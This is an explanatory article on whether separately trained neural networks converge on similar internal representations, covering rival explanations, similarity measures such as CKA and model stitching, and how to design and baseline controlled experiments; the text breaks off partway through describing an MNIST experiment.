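# Testing whether learned representations depend on the loss function, the training data and the architecture

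## The convergence claim and its rival explanations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training algorithm feeds the network examples, scores its outputs and repeatedly shifts the weights a little in whatever direction improves the score. No engineer decides how the network should arrange information internally, yet researchers who compare separately trained networks keep finding similar arrangements. They disagree about the reason. The similarity might come from the world that the networks learn about, or from people training nearly all of them in much the same way on much the same material.

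Suppose one team trains a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to name the object in each picture. A second team trains a network of a different design on Places365, a collection of photographed scenes, to name the kind of place. A researcher then shows both networks the same thousand pictures, the *test stimuli*, which need not come from either collection. Each picture produces a pattern of activity in a given layer of each network. This pattern, written as a list of numbers, is the network's *representation* of the picture.

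Unit 40 in one network has no particular relation to unit 40 in the other, so the researcher can compare which pictures each network represents similarly, rather than comparing the two lists entry by entry. If both networks give a spaniel and a terrier similar patterns and a fire engine a very different one, and this kind of agreement holds across most of the thousand pictures, the representations are similar. *Convergence* means that separately trained networks end up with similar representations, by some stated measure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input. Its kernel, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, is the inner product of the vectors for two inputs, which measures how similarly the network represents them. Alignment between two networks is a similarity score between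 their kernels.

What could the two teams have done differently? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of a deep learning system:

- the architecture, a function f(x; θ) with weights θ;
- the data, a finite sample from some unknown distribution;
- the task, an objective L(θ) that measures performance on those data;
- the learning rule, typically θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the step size, together with a random starting point.

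The *training objective* is what the network is trained to do, including the loss function that scores it. The *data distribution* is the kinds of training examples and how often each occurs. The architecture and learning rule supply most of the *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it readily learns patterns that can appear anywhere.

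The two teams in the example changed architecture, data and objective at once, so if their networks' representations differ, we can't tell which change was responsible. A *controlled comparison* changes one factor and holds the others fixed as far as possible.

### Three statements of the claim

Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, asked this question about individual parts of a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. One was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's space of activations, often just a single neuron, and a circuit is a set of features with the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors in four different image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50).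 In the same four, they found units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to locate the edges of objects. They also found a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, which seems right. They pointed out that two features can fire together and still differ, as detectors of fur texture and dog bodies would. There is probably also a selection effect, since a catalogue of the features that researchers can recognise will tend to overstate how much networks share. For example, InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and few people would think to look for a similar neuron in other networks.

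Convergence matters to interpretability researchers because a feature or method found in one model carries over to others only as far as convergence holds. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Recent results point both ways. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a few hundred features shared by a pair of large vision models were typically enough to recover 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studies how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family use a consistent circuit built on a few localised attention heads (components that move information between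 words). In other families the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over many components, so findings from Qwen models alone would not have generalised to them.

A broader claim concerns whole representations. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies that found that more powerful models resembled one another more than weaker ones did. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues named the possibility that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues adds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as images and text, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, images and sentences are projections of one underlying world, like the shadows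 in Plato's cave, and better models recover more of that world. An experiment could support the Anna Karenina scenario without settling whether this further claim is true.

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Only the first pressure has much to do with the world, because capacity and a preference for simplicity are properties of the learners.

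They also give a derivation for an idealised case. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of observation maps events one-to-one onto measurements, so that nothing gets lost. A contrastive learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, its best solution makes the inner product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

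log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a | b) is the probability of observation a near observation b. This is their pointwise mutual information, which is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would have it. One-to-one observation preserves probabilities. A learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only text therefore arrive at the same kernel.

Real captions omit most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues say that the argument does not strictly hold for lossy observations. A more important limit here is that the probabilities in the formula are those of the events that reached the training set. If people photograph birthday parties far more often than drains, the kernel on which the learners converge will reflect that imbalance.

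John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it concerns concepts more than activations. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, fairly summarizes it as the claim that there are relatively low-dimensional summaries of the world, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. The usual example is a gas in a box. Collisions scramble almost everything about individual molecules, so someone predicting the gas from a distance needs only its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. The hypothesis has three parts, which are that most physical systems allow short summaries of what matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of learner find the same ones.

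Later work made the idea more exact with the *natural latent*, a variable that leaves the parts of a system approximately independent of one another once its value is known, and that an observer can recover from any single part. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as "a major foothold" on the problem. Theorems about such variables do not establish that the world's important variables have these properties or that neural networks find them, and both claims need further evidence.

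### Five explanations of the same observation

When two networks have similar representations, the Platonic and natural abstraction hypotheses favour **structure in the world** as the explanation. Objects persist, animals come in kinds, and a network that predicts well has to track such facts whatever its design.

**Shared human-made data** would produce much the same result. People choose what to photograph, and cameras record roughly the light that human eyes see. A vision model that recognises cars and a language model that predicts sentences about them both learn from records people left while driving, selling and admiring cars. The two models would agree about cars even if the category "car" mattered only to humans. On this argument, human-scale data pull networks into a common basin, a region of possible representations, and other basins probably exist. A network trained only on simulations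 of quantum systems might develop nothing that corresponds to dogs or chairs.

Defenders of the stronger hypotheses reply that although any single dataset is narrow, a capable model trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together should still converge on one representation. Sceptics answer that people built all the instruments that produced these data and chose where to point them, so pooling the data adds variety without removing human selection. This form of the argument is hard to test, because no dataset that people could assemble would count against it. A more modest version is testable, because human selection shapes some data more than others. If it drives convergence, the similarity between models' representations should fall as its influence does.

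After training many generative models, James Betker of OpenAI concluded that nearly every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point on the same dataset, and that the data, rather than the architecture or optimiser, determines its behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is an engineer's impression of what models do, and the number-comparison circuits above show that models can behave similarly with different internals.

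**Shared objectives** are easy to overlook because objectives with different names can require nearly the same thing. Contrastive learning, filling in masked parts of an image and predicting the next word all amount to solving many tasks at once, as Huh and colleagues note. Where two objectives have similar best solutions, large models will find similar representations, so swapping one for the other may show little about whether representations depend on the objective. A sharper test would compare objectives that require different information. For example, a network trained to reconstruct pictures of cars has to represent their colour, which a network trained only to name the cars can ignore.

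**Shared architecture and optimiser** could also explain the convergence. Nearly all the networks in these studies learn by some form of gradient descent, and many use the same methods to discourage complicated solutions. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have become more common as the field has scaled up and settled on best practices, which is consistent with deep regularities but also with researchers imitating one another. Huh and colleagues themselves mention researchers' taste for systems that resemble human minds, and the "hardware lottery", in which designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips.

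Finally, the similarity may be **an artefact of measurement**. Two networks given the same pictures both reflect the similarities among those pictures, even before training. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team at the university re-examined the Platonic results because its members kept asking what the scores meant.

Kulveit (2026) draws on several of these explanations in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post. He accepts that convergence happens and attributes it to learners facing similar pressures in similar environments, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both must move fast through water, but their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same sea and resemble neither. Kulveit expects the concepts of solid objects and arithmetic to recur almost everywhere because they compress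 experience so well. He expects other concepts to depend on the learner's senses, its scale or the human text it reads.

Kulveit's main example concerns architecture. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, yet a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that people could interpret. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark contour and reused the white as snow. The ordinary classifiers' agreement with people had held on natural images but was shallow beyond them. Kulveit worries that a language model's concept of goodness could similarly match the human one until strong optimisation makes the two diverge.

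One reader replied to the post that the difference between natural and convergent abstractions was unclear. The two hypotheses nearly coincide if learners need to share only the pressures to predict well and to economise on time and space, because almost any learner has those. If learners must have more in common, the natural abstraction hypothesis is much weaker. How much learners must share seems to be the main question, and changing one factor of training at a time is one way to investigate it.

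### What each explanation predicts

The table takes each explanation as though it were the whole story. The test stimuli and the measure stay the same throughout.

| If similarity comes from | Only the objective changes | Only the data change | Only the architecture changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Stays high, if the new objective needs the same information | Stays high, if the new data record the same structure richly enough | Stays high, if the network is large enough |
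| Shared human-made data | Stays high | Falls when the new data escape human selection, even if they record the same world | Stays high |
| Shared objectives | Falls, unless both objectives have similar best solutions | Stays high | Stays high |
| Shared architecture and optimiser | Stays high | Stays high | Falls, unless the common optimiser is what matters |
| An artefact of measurement | Barely moves | Barely moves | May shift with the size of the layer, whatever the networks have learned |

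Two explanations for convergence, structure in the world and the use of human-made data, predict different results only when the training data changes, and only for some changes. Replacing ImageNet with Places365 swaps one set of human photographs for another, so both explanations predict that the representations will remain similar. Separating the explanations requires data that people selected differently or hardly at all, or synthetic data whose structure the experimenter controls.

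The world and measurement rows are also hard to tell apart, since a faulty measure would also give a score that never moves. Networks with random weights can help because they have learned nothing about the world. If they score nearly as high as trained networks, the score is little evidence about learning. The "if" clauses in the world row also let a defender explain away any fall in similarity by blaming a small model or poor data, unless the experimenter has fixed in advance what counts as large enough or rich enough.

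Real networks are probably similar because of several of these causes together. If so, every change should reduce the similarity somewhat, and the useful thing to measure is the size of each reduction.

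## Choosing a measure of similarity

The size of a reduction depends on how one measures similarity, and saying that a representation changed is meaningless without specifying which differences to ignore. The order of units in a layer, for example, clearly shouldn't count, because swapping units 40 and 41 along with all the weights attached to them leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Other cases are harder. Rotating a layer's activation space mixes the units but preserves every distance between stimuli. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances but destroys no information, because a second linear map can undo it. A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if the transformation never changes its score. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that the debate over measures has been a debate about invariance,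 because nobody has an external standard for a good similarity score. Researchers can only test a measure on cases where they think they already know the answer.

### One pair of networks under five measures

Suppose four stimuli differ in shape (a = ±1) and colour (b = ±1). Network 1 represents each stimulus as (2a, b), and network 2 represents it as (a, 2b).

| Stimulus | Network 1 | Network 2 |
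|---|---|---|
| Red square (a = 1, b = 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Blue square (a = 1, b = −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Red circle (a = −1, b = 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue circle (a = −1, b = −1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Both networks record shape and colour without error, but shape is more prominent in network 1 and colour in network 2. The two tables of numbers, X and Y, have a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Every column here already averages zero, but with real data the researcher first subtracts each column's mean.

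**Linear regression** predicts one network from the other. The researcher fits each unit of network 1 as a weighted sum of the units of network 2 and reports the share of variance that the fit explains,

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where B holds the weights and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. In the example, B doubles the first unit of network 2 and halves the second, which reproduces network 1 exactly. R² is 1, and it is also 1 in the other direction. The two directions can differ in general, since a network that records more can predict one that records less. Remixing the predicting network by any invertible linear map makes no difference to the score.

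**Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares the kernels from the previous section, the tables of inner products between every pair of stimuli. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. The score is the inner product of the two kernels, scaled so that a representation scores 1 against itself. An algebraic identity turns this into a comparison of units, which is easier to compute by hand:

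CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

In the example, YᵀX has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 64 + 64 = 128. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 4 and 16, so each has norm √272. The score is 128/272 = 8/17, or about 0.47. Rotating either network's representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it.

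**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** supplied the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each stimulus i, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each network, N₁(i) and N₂(i), and then averages the share that the two lists have in common over all n stimuli:

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)|.

In network 1 the red square is at distance 2 from the blue square, 4 from the red circle and about 4.5 from the blue circle. In network 2 it is at distance 2 from the red circle and 4 from the blue square. Its nearest neighbour therefore has the same shape in network 1 and the same colour in network 2. The same is true of the other three stimuli, so with k = 1 the overlap is 0.

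With k = 2 the score is 1, because the stimulus that differs in both respects is the farthest in both networks. Using only four stimuli exaggerates the effect of k, but k matters in real comparisons too. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score must reach 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. The effect of k therefore depends on the number of stimuli. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that enlarging the set at a fixed k brings each stimulus's nearest neighbours closer to it, so the measure compares the networks at a finer scale. A lower score on a larger set may reflect this change of scale.

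*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap depends on which points are neighbours, not on how far away they are. A distortion that changes all the distances but keeps their order does not change overlap, but it can lower CKA.

**One-to-one matching** tests whether individual units correspond. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, paired the units of separately trained networks this way, and also looked for one-to-many and many-to-many matches. The usual score is the largest total covariance over all pairings p, max_p Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Yₚ₍ᵢ₎). If each unit has unit variance, this is a sum of correlations. In the example, shape pairs with shape and colour with colour, and both correlations are 1. If we rotate network 2 by 45 degrees, each of its units mixes shape and colour, and the average correlation under the best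 pairing falls to about 0.67. The rotation would not change the scores from regression, CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap.

**Model stitching** tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher freezes both networks, joins the lower layers of a sender to the upper layers of a receiver, and trains only a simple layer between them, the stitch. Let r be the sender's lower layers, s the stitch, A the receiver, A_top its upper layers, and L the error on some task. The *stitching penalty* is

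min_s L(A_top ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A),

which is the error that the swap adds. To stitch network 1 into network 2, the stitch halves the first number and doubles the second. The upper layers then receive exactly what they received before, and the penalty is zero on any task.

| Measure | Changes that never affect the score | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting network; rotation or uniform rescaling of the predicted one | 1 in both directions |
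| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 8/17, about 0.47 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Rotation, uniform rescaling, any change that keeps the order of distances | 0 |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | Reordering the units, rescaling single units by positive factors | 1 |
| Stitching with a linear layer | Any invertible linear map of the sender | No penalty |

The same two networks are identical, partly similar or wholly different, depending on the measure. All three results are valid, because the measures differ in whether they include the relative prominence of shape and colour as part of the representation.

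The same disagreement occurs with large trained networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) rescales individual units by different amounts without changing the "knowledge matrix" that the paper uses to describe a network's computation. It then measures the Procrustes distance between the original and rescaled representations, which is the difference that remains after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. In three image networks, this distance was 23–30% of its maximum. Such rescaling does not affect canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a symmetric relative of regression that finds the best-correlated directions in two networks.

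### Variance and importance

Kornblith and colleagues wanted prominence to count. Gradient descent itself is sensitive to scale, and in simple linear models it learns along high-variance directions first. They also found that networks trained from different seeds (the random numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data) agree on their largest directions of variation. A measure that discards scale would discard this agreement. Written out, linear CKA is

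Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²),

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the main patterns of variation across the stimuli in each network, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variance that they carry. CCA uses the same overlaps between patterns but gives them all equal weight.

Ignoring scale also has a practical drawback. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. For example, with a thousand pictures and two thousand independent units, regression can exactly fit any set of responses to those pictures. Fitting the weights on some stimuli and scoring them on others reduces this problem.

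To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one at the same depth. With CKA, the layer at the same depth came out as most similar 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of CCA. This is good evidence that CKA can distinguish layers in convolutional networks. Its advantage was much smaller in transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well. The test also doesn't show that two networks with a high CKA compute the same things. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, in work from 2023, researchers changed CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computed.

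More seriously, variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to compute an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features had separate outputs, and the networks learned both perfectly. Yet *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%.

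The weak signal affected the network's output. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for the hard feature, the network's output changed for that feature but not for the easy one. This took a smaller shift than changing the output for the easy feature.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features sooner. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also take several forms that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads their variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs.

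A convergence experiment might vary several of the other influences. For example, features present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks again learned all of them perfectly. Changing the data distribution could therefore lower CKA even if the networks still computed the same features.

Architecture also affected how much variance each feature accounted for. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which have extra connections that skip over layers, shape accounted for the most, even though colour was still the easiest feature to learn. These networks are similar to the imaginary pair above. The difference did not hold up in a task with three objects, where colour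 and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of ResNets.

To show the effect on CKA and regression, we can add a third network to the example, one that represents shape as 2a and does not represent colour at all. Its CKA with network 1 is 0.97, while network 2, which represents both shape and colour, scores only 0.47. Regression from the third network still explains 80% of the variance in network 1. In general, if one feature has ten times the variance of another in both networks, agreement on it counts ten times as much in regression and about a hundred times as much in CKA.

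Lampinen and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks using representational similarity analysis. This method is related to CKA and correlates two networks' tables of pairwise distances. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look especially similar even to one another.

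This matters for convergence because high similarity across many models might mean that they all learned the same easy features, while the rest of what they compute goes unmeasured. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the more optimistic one that real constraints push learners towards the same solutions.

A better measure probably would not fix the problem on its own. Giving every direction equal weight would add a lot of noise, because most directions in a layer have no effect on the output. Linear probes, linear classifiers trained to read a property from the activations, are less sensitive to variance, but the usual methods for preventing overfitting bring back some of that sensitivity. A later section describes a related gap in language models between periodic spikes in how they represent numbers and what a probe can read. When the experimenter knows the relevant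 features in advance, it seems best to report each one separately and check by intervention that the network uses it.

### What stitching found, and what it missed

Stitching can avoid the variance problem because the receiver's upper layers respond to the features their computation depends on, even those with low variance. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) to test their Anna Karenina scenario.

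They first trained pairs of networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using several architectures. Stitching the two networks in a pair together at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points of error. They then took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, by three different methods, and stitched them into one trained with labels. This added at most about 5 points of error. Using lower layers with random weights added much more error, especially when the join was deep in the network, so the stitch alone did not explain the small increases between trained networks.

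Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others on pictures of which 10% or 50% had random labels. The first half of these networks' layers worked as well in a standard network as its own first half did. The substitution failed only when all the labels were random. Better representations could also improve a weaker network. For example, replacing the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with layers trained on 25,000 reduced its error.

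For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with labels and one without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer stitching. They pointed out that adding a thousand random, useless units to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, whereas a stitch can discard them. At the time, these results strongly supported the view that good networks have similar internal representations.

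Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) later weakened that reading in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, which showed that networks can stitch together successfully while representing very different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape, which it did with 99.0% accuracy, and another to classify plain patches of colour with no digits in them. They then joined the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers. Whichever layer they joined them at, the combined network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the lower layers with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and these stitched into a digit network just as well.

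A stitch can apparently succeed by taking any ten well-separated clusters and moving each to a region that the receiver assigns to one of its ten classes. Random lower layers fail this test because they don't separate the classes. The 2021 results therefore show that differently trained networks separate the classes in ways that a simple map can align. This is a real similarity, but a weaker one than shared features. Although the stitch in the colour and noise experiments was trained on a different task from the receiver's own, Smith and colleagues got the same outcome in the standard setting. They used coloured digits that could be classified by either colour or shape, and a sender that had learned to use colour could be stitched into a receiver that had learned to use shape.

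Part of the problem seems to be how the stitch is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that training on task error can make a different layer look more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. This happens because the stitch produces activations unlike any that the receiver normally gets. The paper's alternative, direct matching, trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations and tests task performance only afterwards. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict because it penalises differences that later layers would ignore. It proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiver's activations from the join up to the second-last layer.

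One-to-one matching of units is a much stricter test, and it finds correspondingly less similarity. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) compared image networks that differed only in random seed. Widening the networks by a factor of up to 32 barely changed how well their units matched. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two networks with random weights.

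A second experiment suggests that single units are not arbitrary. The researchers took a network with 92% accuracy, rotated its layers at random one after another, and retrained the layers above each time. Retraining could not undo the damage, and the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained. It seems that a network depends on its particular units, but that different seeds lead to different ones. Copying the first two blocks of layers from one network to another made the remaining units match much better. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to carry a catalogue of single-unit features from model to model, like the "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues imagined.

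### Matching the measure to the question

**Is the same information available?** If "available" means that a linear map can recover the information, the natural choice is regression in both directions, scored on held-out stimuli. Each known feature should also get its own score, because the total can stay high even when a feature is lost. Measures that ignore linear maps also fit identifiability theories, which prove that under stated assumptions every optimal model recovers the same hidden variables up to a simple transformation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) prefers them for this reason, without claiming that they are right in general. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the broader point that a measure's invariances implicitly define which predictors are assumed to use the representation.

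CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap both measure whether two networks arrange the stimuli in the same way. CKA suits cases where the relative sizes of differences matter, such as testing whether a new data distribution has made colour more prominent. Nearest-neighbour overlap suits cases where only local resemblance matters, or where distances in the two networks may not be on the same scale, as with images and text. It should be computed for several values of k, the number of neighbours, on a fixed set of stimuli.

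Only stitching directly tests whether one network's layers can replace another's. A low stitching penalty needs support from direct matching and from a control in which the sender network uses a different cue.

Testing whether a finding about a particular unit carries over to another network requires one-to-one matching of units. A high CKA can't be used to show that it does, because any rotation of the units would give the same CKA.

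Before seeing any results, researchers should choose both the similarity measure and the layers to compare. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), taking the best score over many pairs of layers inflates the measured similarity. The next section covers this problem and corrections for chance similarity.

Using two measures is often more informative than using one. If changing the objective lowers the CKA between two networks, but linear regression can still predict each network's representations from the other's, the networks probably encode the same information with different prominence. If regression also fails, one network may lack some of the information in the other, or may encode it in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

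The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims more than its measure of similarity can establish. In the idealised derivation described earlier, all learners arrive at the same kernel, so every distance would match across learners. Shi and colleagues point out that this is the strongest criterion in their ordering of measures, while the evidence came from nearest-neighbour overlap, which is near the weakest. Two networks could share every neighbour and still differ on most distances, so high overlap is compatible with the hypothesis but is far from establishing it.

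## Planning the runs and setting baselines

The next decision is which networks to train. Suppose a team wants to compare three objectives, three datasets and three architectures. In a *factorial design*, it trains networks with every combination, which makes 27 training recipes. Five seeds for each recipe give 135 networks, which form 9,045 pairs.

| What differs between the two networks | Pairs |
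|---|---|
| Only the seed | 270 |
| The seed and one factor | 2,025 (675 for each factor) |
| The seed and two factors | 4,050 |
| The seed and all three factors | 2,700 |

A smaller plan starts from one reference recipe and changes a single factor at a time, which takes only seven recipes and 35 runs. But the team then tests each new objective on only one dataset and in one architecture, so it can't tell whether the objective would matter more with other data or another architecture.

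An invented example with two objectives and two datasets shows what we can learn by crossing the factors. The numbers are average similarities between networks trained with different seeds.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Different objective | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Changing the objective lowers similarity by 0.25, and changing the data lowers it by 0.10. If the effects added up, changing both would lower similarity by 0.35, to 0.50. It actually falls to 0.40, so the *interaction* is −0.10, which means that changing the objective lowers similarity more when the data differ too.

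The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If each change multiplied similarity by a fixed fraction instead of subtracting a fixed amount, we would expect a similarity of 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.53, and the shortfall would be 0.13. Scores near the chance level have little room to fall, which can produce a positive interaction regardless of what the networks have learned.

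### Counting models, not pairs

The 9,045 pairs carry much less information than 9,045 independent measurements. Each network appears in 134 of them, so one run that trained badly can lower 134 scores. A standard test that treats the pairs as independent will give error bars that are far too narrow.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they correlate brain scans between people. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* compares 67 participants, each of whom appears in 66 pairs. Its statistical models account for this overlap by including a random effect for each of the two people in a pair. *Individuals who see the good in the bad engage distinctive default network* uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample thousands of times, and it redraws people rather than pairs. Some people are then drawn more than once and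 paired with themselves. The calculation leaves out these pairs because they correlate perfectly.

The same procedure works for networks. The team draws five runs with replacement from each recipe, discards any pair that matches a run with itself, and recomputes the averages and the interaction. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval for each quantity.

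The stimuli are also a sample, so the choice of stimuli adds uncertainty to the comparison. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of BERT language models trained from different seeds, proposes a "Multi-Bootstrap" that accounts for variation from both the seeds and the finite test set. Bootstrapping stimuli can inflate nearest-neighbour overlap, because it samples with replacement and two copies of the same picture are nearest neighbours in every network. Repeating the comparison on several separate sets of stimuli avoids this.

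These intervals show how much the results might vary with new seeds, but not with new objectives, and three objectives are too few to say much about a fourth. Every run should have its own seed. If networks with different objectives started from the same weights, while repeat runs of one recipe started from different weights, the shared starting weights could make the objective's effect look smaller than it is.

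### Seeds and training history as the ceiling

The similarity between runs that differ only in seed is the ceiling for other comparisons. A similarity of 0.60 between runs with different objectives is a large drop if the ceiling is 0.85 but a very small one if it is 0.62.

The ceiling varies within a network. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an AlexNet-style network on ImageNet from different seeds, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. In the first layer, some units had almost perfect counterparts in another copy, while others had a best match with a correlation of only about 0.3. Units matched best on average in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. A team therefore needs a separate ceiling for each layer and each measure.

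The difference between models trained with different random seeds also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. It measured how far the models' predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) diverged between seeds.

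At the start, all the copies gave every token roughly the same probability. They became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. From then until about step 2,000, they learned to use context and diverged sharply, even though every copy's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started. Copies agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

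These results concern outputs, and representations may behave differently. The results are still a good reason to compare networks at the same stage of training and to be careful about assuming that better models are more alike.

The learning rule affects the ceiling as well. Suppose a network computes its output as Wh, where h is the representation and W is a table of weights. The weights can undo any invertible linear map V of the representation, which leaves the output unchanged:

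Wh = (WV⁻¹)(Vh).

The task therefore can't determine V. Linear autoencoders are simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Shi and colleagues proved that when these networks are trained with an idealised form of gradient descent, their starting weights determine how much V stretches the representation, regardless of the amount of training data.

With plain gradient descent, they compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several sample sizes, and no pair met their criteria for agreement on CKA, distances or neighbours. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. A team that changes the objective should therefore keep weight decay the same, or measure a new ceiling. In image networks, weight decay also brought the runs' distances into agreement, but with enough data their neighbours agreed even without it, contrary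 to the prediction.

Two runs can also differ in what they learned earlier. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 first and the other learned 5–9 first. After each had learned the remaining digits, both trained on all ten, with the same examples in the same sequence.

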